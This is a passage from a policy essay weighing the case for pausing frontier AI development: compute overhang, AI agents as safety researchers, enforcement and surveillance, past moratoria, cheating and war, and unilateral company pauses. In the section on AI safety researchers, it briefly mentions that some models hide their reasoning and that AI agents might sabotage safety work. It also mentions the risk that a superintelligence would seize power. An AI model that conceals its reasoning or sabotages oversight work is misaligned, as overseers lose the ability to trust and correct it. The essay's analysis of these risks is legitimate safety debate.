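Without a pause, developers would reach 12 times the present level after one year, 144 times after two and 1,728 times after three, and could study the systems they built. If a three-year pause stopped only training, they could go straight to 1,728 times the present level when it ended. If that were enough to build a superintelligence, the pause would have delayed it only by the months needed to train it. Everyone would also have missed the chance to learn from the weaker systems in between. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, which nobody could control.

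The real jump would probably be smaller. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models on them, and a pause would stop researchers from training large models, which is how they discover many improvements. Developers also wouldn't have to use all the computing power at once. If regulators set a safety standard for each new level of capability, as Carlsmith suggests, developers could resume in steps. But regulators would have to keep controls in place after the pause officially ended, when rivals would be most tempted to race.

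Short pauses leave little time for an overhang to develop. At the same growth rates, effective computing power would grow by a factor of about 3.5 during the six months proposed in the 2023 letter, and would not quite double during Amodei's longest standard wait of 90 days. A long ban that covered only training would be much riskier.

The strictest proposals try to prevent this. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban both the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms. The MIRI draft treaty would limit research, which would slow the growth that comes from better algorithms. It would not end chip production, so the stock of chips could still grow, but members couldn't use it for large training runs. If a single monitored project took over when the ban ended, as the draft suggests, it could increase computing power gradually. Lifland's proposed halt would stop AI research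 and development in the United States, but chip production could continue, as could research in other countries until they agreed to stop.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Bostrom expects the windfall partly because a powerful system could help make itself safer. METR's November tests suggest that AI is already good at the coding this would require but much weaker at the judgement.

Models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and some safety research resembles those tasks. Once people can measure a failure, such as a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, an AI agent can repeatedly try ways to reduce it and check the score. Agents can't work this way on the risk that a superintelligence would seize power if it could, because nobody has a score for that.

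Training methods may explain the difference. According to MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The method is harder to use when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when results take a long time to appear, as they do after a team picks a new line of research.

The models did badly on METR's tests of judgement. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Designing evaluations is a large part of safety research, so the models are weak at some of the work a pause is supposed to make time for.

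The difference between checkable work and judgement affects when a pause would be most useful. Suppose AI makes checkable work ten times as fast but doesn't speed up work that needs judgement. If 95 per cent of the work of making AI more capable is checkable, that work goes 6.9 times as fast overall. If only 80 per cent of safety research is checkable, it goes 3.6 times as fast. These shares are invented, but if the real share is also lower for safety research, AI assistance will put safety research further behind for as long as both kinds of work continue. A pause on capability research would let safety research keep its speed-up without falling further behind.

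Bostrom recommends pausing once capable AI agents exist. AI's strength at work that can be checked supports this timing, because a month of pause would then produce more research than it would have before. Such agents already exist to some extent, which weakens the case for rushing to build stronger ones before pausing. A developer could assign thousands of agents to work on every failure it knows how to measure.

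AI's judgement has so far lagged behind its coding ability, which is a reason not to count on a very large windfall. If AI can't tell good safety proposals from bad ones, people will have to choose the agents' projects and decide whether to believe the results. Some unreleased models hide their reasoning, so people would also have to check that the agents weren't sabotaging the work. Human judgement would then limit the pace of safety work whether the pause came early or late, so waiting for stronger AI before pausing would help less than Bostrom assumes. Stronger systems may yet acquire this judgement.

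It would also be hard to add more human judgement quickly. Researchers may need years of practice to learn which safety projects are worth pursuing, so a pause of a few months would end before many new researchers had learned this. A government that planned to pause late would do better to start training them now.

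## Whether a pause could itself do lasting damage

A pause that made AI safer could still raise total existential risk if the pause itself did enough damage. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could go wrong. He doesn't rank them or give probabilities, and several would be bad without threatening humanity's survival. A recession, for example, matters to total existential risk only if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely. The table sorts the 14 by that test.

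| What could go wrong | Existential or merely costly | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, and people refuse a later one | Existential | Superintelligence could arrive with less preparation |
| Work moves underground or to less careful developers | Existential | The eventual launch becomes riskier |
| An exemption for national security moves the work to armies | Existential | Coups become easier and alignment work may be worse |
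| The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value | Existential | Rival states race harder |
| Countries cheat, or accuse each other of cheating | Existential | Secret projects or war could follow |
| The world spends longer exposed to other dangers | Existential | This is the background risk |
| Enforcement creates a powerful control apparatus | Existential | A tyranny could become permanent |
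| Unused computing power or better algorithms pile up | Existential | AI could advance too abruptly to control |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent | Existential | Humanity might never reach safety or most of its potential |
| Bad regulation adds paperwork and slows useful products | Costly | Governments can repeal it |
| No disaster follows, and people stop believing the warnings | Costly | New evidence could restore their trust |
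| Recession and pessimism make people more tribal | Costly | Countries have recovered from many recessions |
| Some campaigners turn to extremism | Costly | The violence would probably be local |
| AI companies close ranks and sideline safety researchers | Costly | Companies can rehire them |

The line between the two groups isn't sharp. For example, if companies sidelined their safety researchers just before building a superintelligence, they might not have time to rehire them. Still, most of the lesser harms would threaten humanity only if they led to something worse.

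Several of the harms come from campaigning for a pause, so they could happen even if governments reject one. Other harms are unlikely to occur together, so critics can't simply add them up. For example, a pause too weak to stop secret laboratories probably wouldn't produce a worldwide police state. Bostrom also mentions possible good side effects, such as more money for safety research from people who prefer it to a pause.

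The essay *AI pause the case for ASAP* disputes the fear that an early pause would use up people's willingness to stop. It argues that nobody can stop AI development at a moment's notice, so people who wait for the ideal moment will miss it. It also suggests that one pause would make another more likely. American policy on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, offers slight support for this. The government suspended funding for some of this work in 2014, resumed it in 2017 and suspended funding again in 2025.

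### Whether enforcement would need a police state

Nora Belrose doubts that governments could establish a global pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, she adds that the institutions needed to enforce one would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely. In the online discussion that followed, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 per cent if a global pause took effect, and the existential risk from a failure of alignment at only 1 or 2 per cent.

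On those figures, a pause would be much worse than no pause even if it removed all the risk from AI. Her estimate for tyranny is so high that many people who worry about AI much more than she does would also have to reject a pause if they accepted it. Someone who expected a pause to cut AI risk from 50 to 20 per cent would also have to expect it to raise the risk of tyranny by at least 30 percentage points.

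A critic asked whether Belrose was imagining a new world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspectors. She said an ordinary treaty was possible, but thought a pause would very likely need some form of global government. The critic replied that countries had mostly contained nuclear weapons without one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, inspectors visit nuclear sites around the world, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But the treaty let the five countries that had already tested these weapons keep them, while a pause on AI would have to restrain those in the lead.

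Matthew Barnett (a different person from the MIRI researcher who helped propose the Off Switch) explained in 2023 why enforcement might become more oppressive over time:

1. A country that broke a global ban could become extremely rich. Governments haven't managed to close tax havens, which offer a much smaller prize.
2. The price of computing power has fallen by half every two or three years since 1945, and better algorithms reduce the amount that developers need.
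3. Eventually a small group could afford to train a dangerous system.
4. To prevent this, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers and suppress research that people now publish freely.

He quotes a scene Bostrom wrote to show how far such monitoring could go. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, and officers watch the feed whenever a computer detects suspicious activity.

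Max Hodak raised a similar objection in November 2026, when he warned of "an exhaustive surveillance state." He was answering Dan Hendrycks, who, as Constantin reported, wanted an indefinite pause on only the biggest training runs, with exemptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold and voice models. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to their existing models, and they could use the time to make those models more secure and help repair critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said he had once preferred narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years.

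Supporters of a pause reply that governments can find big training runs without watching everyone. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, would take about 12,000 H100 chips 100 days if each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The chips alone would cost more than $350 million at 2025 prices and draw about 8 megawatts, roughly as much as 7,000 American homes. A government could look for a site like that in sales records and electricity bills.

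This reply weakens the longer a ban lasts. If better algorithms kept cutting the number of operations needed to a third each year, then after six years the same result would take only sixteen H100s, the most computing power the MIRI draft would let anyone own without monitoring. If the ban slowed the yearly reduction to a factor of 1.3, this would take 25 years. Barnett thinks the improvements come mostly from small experiments, which a limit on large runs would not stop.

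A pause of a few years on the largest training runs doesn't need anything like Hodak's surveillance state, but a ban lasting decades might, unless it also held back research. The MIRI draft would hold back research partly by interviewing the fairly small number of researchers with the relevant skills. This would seriously intrude on them and on scientific freedom, but most people's lives would hardly change.

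An oppressive system of enforcement would be an existential catastrophe only if it lasted. Barnett points out that decades of communist rule still affect how East Germans vote, which supports his claim that a bad regime has lasting effects. The East German state itself, however, fell after 40 years. Its citizens could see a freer and richer country next door, but a world government would have no neighbours, which makes it more worrying than any past dictatorship. This is also a reason to prefer enforcement by separate states that check one another, as the United States and China would under the MIRI draft.

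Refusing to pause also carries a risk of tyranny. A company or government that built a superintelligence that obeyed it would have a better tool for controlling people than any inspectorate. Belrose's 30 to 40 per cent is therefore too high an estimate of the risk a pause would add, unless she thinks the risk without a pause is close to zero.

### Whether anyone would lift the ban

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10 to 50 per cent. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end, so his estimate includes bans that would eventually end. Governments might openly choose an indefinite ban, keep extending a temporary one, or regulate AI so strictly that nobody could build it in practice. Barnett compared the last possibility to nuclear power in the United States, where new plants are legal but capacity has barely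 grown since 1990.

He thinks governments would find it hard to end a pause, for two reasons. If developers have to prove a system is safe, they may be unable to do so for decades. And if a compute overhang has built up, lifting the ban could cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities. The longer a government waits, the bigger and more frightening that jump becomes, so the government may keep putting off the decision.

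A pause might also cause investors to lose interest. wolajacy argues that only cheaper computing power and growing investment drive AI forward. The first works slowly, and the second depends on momentum and market sentiment. wolajacy cites the market's reaction to the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a sign of how easily investors take fright. By this argument, a pause would break the momentum, and AI would then advance only as fast as computing power became cheaper.

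Even if all this happened, the result would be a delay. Suppose a pause cut the money available for training by 90 per cent, and investment never recovered. If the price of computing power halved every two and a half years, developers could afford today's training runs again after about eight years. Investors also came back after funding collapsed in the AI "winters" of the 1970s and the late 1980s.

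Grace has argued that people won't forget a technology this valuable. She also questions why anyone would make huge sacrifices to keep the decision with the present generation, as if later ones would be less able to act for themselves. Later generations would probably know more about the risks than we do. If they still chose not to build superintelligence, they might have good reasons.

A simple formula shows how much an indefinite ban would add to total existential risk. Let *b* be the yearly background risk and *l* the yearly chance that people lift the ban. The chance that some other catastrophe comes first is

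b/(b + l)

The table uses the invented background risk of 0.1 per cent a year.

| Yearly chance of lifting the ban | Average length of the ban, if no catastrophe ends it | Chance that another catastrophe comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 1% |
| 2% | 50 years | 5% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 17% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 50% |

A ban that people find hard to lift would therefore add several percentage points of risk, but it could easily remove more than that. The danger becomes very large only if the ban is almost impossible to lift. Public indifference is unlikely to keep a ban in place for centuries, since a single interested country could reopen the question. A world government that refused to give up its powers could keep one in place that long, so permanence is a bigger worry under the kind of enforcement that Belrose fears.

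### What happened to earlier moratoria

Barnett divides past moratoria on technology into those that were soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. There are few cases, but they give some idea of what determines whether a moratorium becomes permanent.

| Moratorium | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, from 1974 | Most resumed after a conference in 1975 | Scientists agreed on safety measures |
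| American funding for some gain-of-function research, from 2014 | The government lifted it in 2017 | Officials adopted a new review process |
| Nuclear tests, from 1958 | It collapsed in 1961, and a treaty banned most kinds of test in 1963 | The Soviet Union resumed testing, then both sides wanted limits |
| Human cloning, from the late 1990s | Bans remain in many countries | It is unsafe, widely disliked and of little commercial value |
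| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors, from 2011 | A three-month suspension became a complete phase-out | Voters and most parties already opposed nuclear power |

Recombinant DNA is the most encouraging case for supporters of a pause. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the altered organisms might spread disease. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and matched containment to the danger of each experiment. Riskier work needed better-sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside. Research resumed and gave rise to the biotechnology industry.

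The biologists who stopped in 1974 wanted to resume their work, so they had a strong incentive to find acceptable conditions. AI companies have the same incentive. But the biologists could agree on what would make an experiment safer, and they could start with weakened organisms. AI researchers don't yet have an equivalent for superintelligence. The gain-of-function suspension also ended with a procedure, which required a review of each risky project. Carlsmith's idea of a safety standard for each new level of AI would offer a similar way to end a pause.

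Bans on human cloning have lasted largely because so few people want to clone a person. Far more money and ambition go into building superintelligence, so a ban on it is less likely to last and harder to enforce. Germany's ban on nuclear power is a better example for Barnett, because the technology was useful and the ban still grew. But other countries kept building reactors, so even if the ban was a mistake, it didn't stop humanity from using nuclear power. Under a global ban on AI, no other country would be free to continue developing the technology if the ban proved to be a mistake.

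Barnett counts nuclear testing as a moratorium that governments made permanent, but it broke down before a treaty made part of it permanent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion ever, and the United States soon resumed testing too. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground. Each side could detect the banned tests from a distance, but underground tests were easy to confuse with earthquakes, and the two sides couldn't agree on inspections.

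For AI, this suggests that governments will find it easier to ban very large training runs than small experiments or research. It also shows that a pause based on promises is weak. If one side prepares to resume while the other relaxes, the end of the pause can be more dangerous than its beginning.

### Cheating, secret programmes and war

In Scott Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter of a pause keeps explaining that the proposal would bind China as well as the United States. The supporter admits there are real reasons to worry that China might refuse to join, or agree and then cheat in secret, and that American agencies might secretly cheat too.

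The worst precedent for a pause is the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, and outsiders learned the programme's size only after scientists defected. A secret AI programme would need far fewer people, but it would be easier to find if it used a large data centre.

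Inspections would help, but some readers of Alexander's dialogue doubted that the American military would admit Chinese inspectors. One feared that both governments would negotiate weak rules so that both could cheat. There is some reason for hope, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections when they distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now. From 1988, each country's inspectors visited the other's missile bases to check that it was destroying a whole class of nuclear missiles. But those inspectors were counting missiles, and an inspector in a data centre would have to find out what the chips were computing without learning military secrets.

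An openly agreed military exemption could be almost as bad as cheating on the pause. Bostrom warns that it would shift AI work towards weapons and away from public scrutiny. Another reader pointed out that outside alignment researchers could study only old public models while the secret military ones kept improving. The pause would then slow safety research more than it slowed the most dangerous development. Yudkowsky's call for a moratorium with no exception for governments avoids this problem, but governments would find it much harder to accept.

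Enforcement could also lead to war. Yudkowsky's defenders say that he wants an alliance of states to enforce a treaty, as they might one on nuclear or biological weapons, and that this is quite different from encouraging private violence. But one of them agrees that people must face the fact that such a treaty involves a willingness to use nuclear weapons.

Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Neither attack started a major war, but Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. The invasion shows the danger of acting on suspicion, and that danger could be greater when enforcing an AI pause, because a hidden training run might leave even less evidence than a hidden weapons factory.

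A war between the United States and China could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity. Suppose enforcing a pause had a 5 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, and such a war had a 5 per cent chance of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. The pause would then add 0.25 percentage points to total existential risk. This is small compared with the fall in AI risk that most supporters expect, though it could outweigh the benefit of a pause that barely improved safety. The number of deaths would be a strong reason to avoid such a war even if it posed no existential risk.

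A race to build superintelligence also risks war, because a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack before that happened. A treaty would give that government a way to check on its rival first, so a pause could either raise or lower the risk of war.

### If one company or country stops alone

If some developers cheat on a pause, the honest ones are stopped while the cheaters continue. Some people think a company should accept that position from the start. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, calls this view SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he describes it, a company that takes the danger of misaligned AI seriously must stop even if it expects its competitors to continue. Its employees, including those who work on safety, should resign, and a country that shares the concern should restrict AI without waiting for others.

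Alexander opposes this, but he supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A and hopes would last for decades. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he repeats that his first choice is for "everyone including governments" to stop together. His second choice is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment.

That second choice is the core of his Plan C, which applies if the world fails to agree on a global pause. The more careful companies would stay ahead of the others until they were about to build superintelligence. They would then stop together and use their lead for alignment research, with help from the very advanced AI they had built. They would release a superintelligence at the last moment before a less careful company could beat them to it. Alexander calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better in those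 circumstances. Nobody can carry out the plan if the careful companies have already left the race.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that much of humanity's chance of survival may depend on the fallback plan, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that moderate calls to stop would hurt that plan. He expects reasonable ones to help both plans on balance, and he thinks employees who resign and explain why give an effective warning. Unlike Alexander, he starts from the presumption that someone building a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that the existence of competitors may not be one. He adds that the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, since both men want people to campaign for a global pause.

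The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Plan C is in practice another plan to race. Its followers believe they are the good side and must get to powerful AI before the bad side does, which is also what more aggressive nationalists believe. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, but if every company that trusted itself followed Plan C, they would all speed up. Alexander would answer that refusing to race doesn't help if the others ignore the example.

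Plan C also depends on the company having a long enough lead to do useful safety work. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, attributes a similar strategy to Anthropic and estimates that the company would end up with less than a month to spend on alignment. On Bostrom's schedule for very fast safety progress, three months' work cuts a 20 per cent risk to about 15 per cent, but one month's cuts it only to about 18 per cent. A smaller lead makes Plan C less valuable, so a company gives up less by stopping.

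Irving thinks Alexander attacks a weak version of the unilateral pause, and says Alexander admits this deep in his post. In Irving's conditional version, the company could start with a definition of "pause" that suited its existing teams, and later adjust it to match what other companies and governments were willing to do. That would be much quicker than negotiating a common definition before anyone stopped.

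The effect of the company's stopping on total existential risk depends on how likely it is to bring about a wider pause. Suppose a less careful rival would launch at a risk of 20 per cent, and a global pause would reduce the total risk to 5 per cent. The table compares stopping with carrying on under Plan C.

| What the leading company does | Risk if nobody follows | Chance of starting a global pause needed to break even |
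|---|---|---|
| Gives up a three-month lead for good | 20% | 35% |
| Gives up a one-month lead for good | 20% | 13% |
| Pauses for one month of a three-month lead, then resumes | 16% | 14% |

These figures are illustrations, and they leave out any safety work done during the pause. They also assume that the leading company would spend its lead on safety. But they show how the two sides can reasonably disagree. A company with a long lead should probably not give it up for a small chance of changing other people's minds, whereas a company with hardly any lead has little to lose by pausing. The case for a short, conditional pause depends much less on others following the example than the case for leaving for good does.

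Countries face a similar choice. If the United States stopped alone and China continued, the American lead would shrink, leaving less time for a later pause that might do more good. Lifland's group therefore wants the United States to stop first but resume if talks with China fail, which is roughly Irving's plan on a national scale.

Irving doesn't think a conditional pause is easy to arrange. A company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were slowing down because of its example, and he says companies seldom act on such evidence. A company losing customers during its pause would be tempted to decide quickly that its rivals weren't following.
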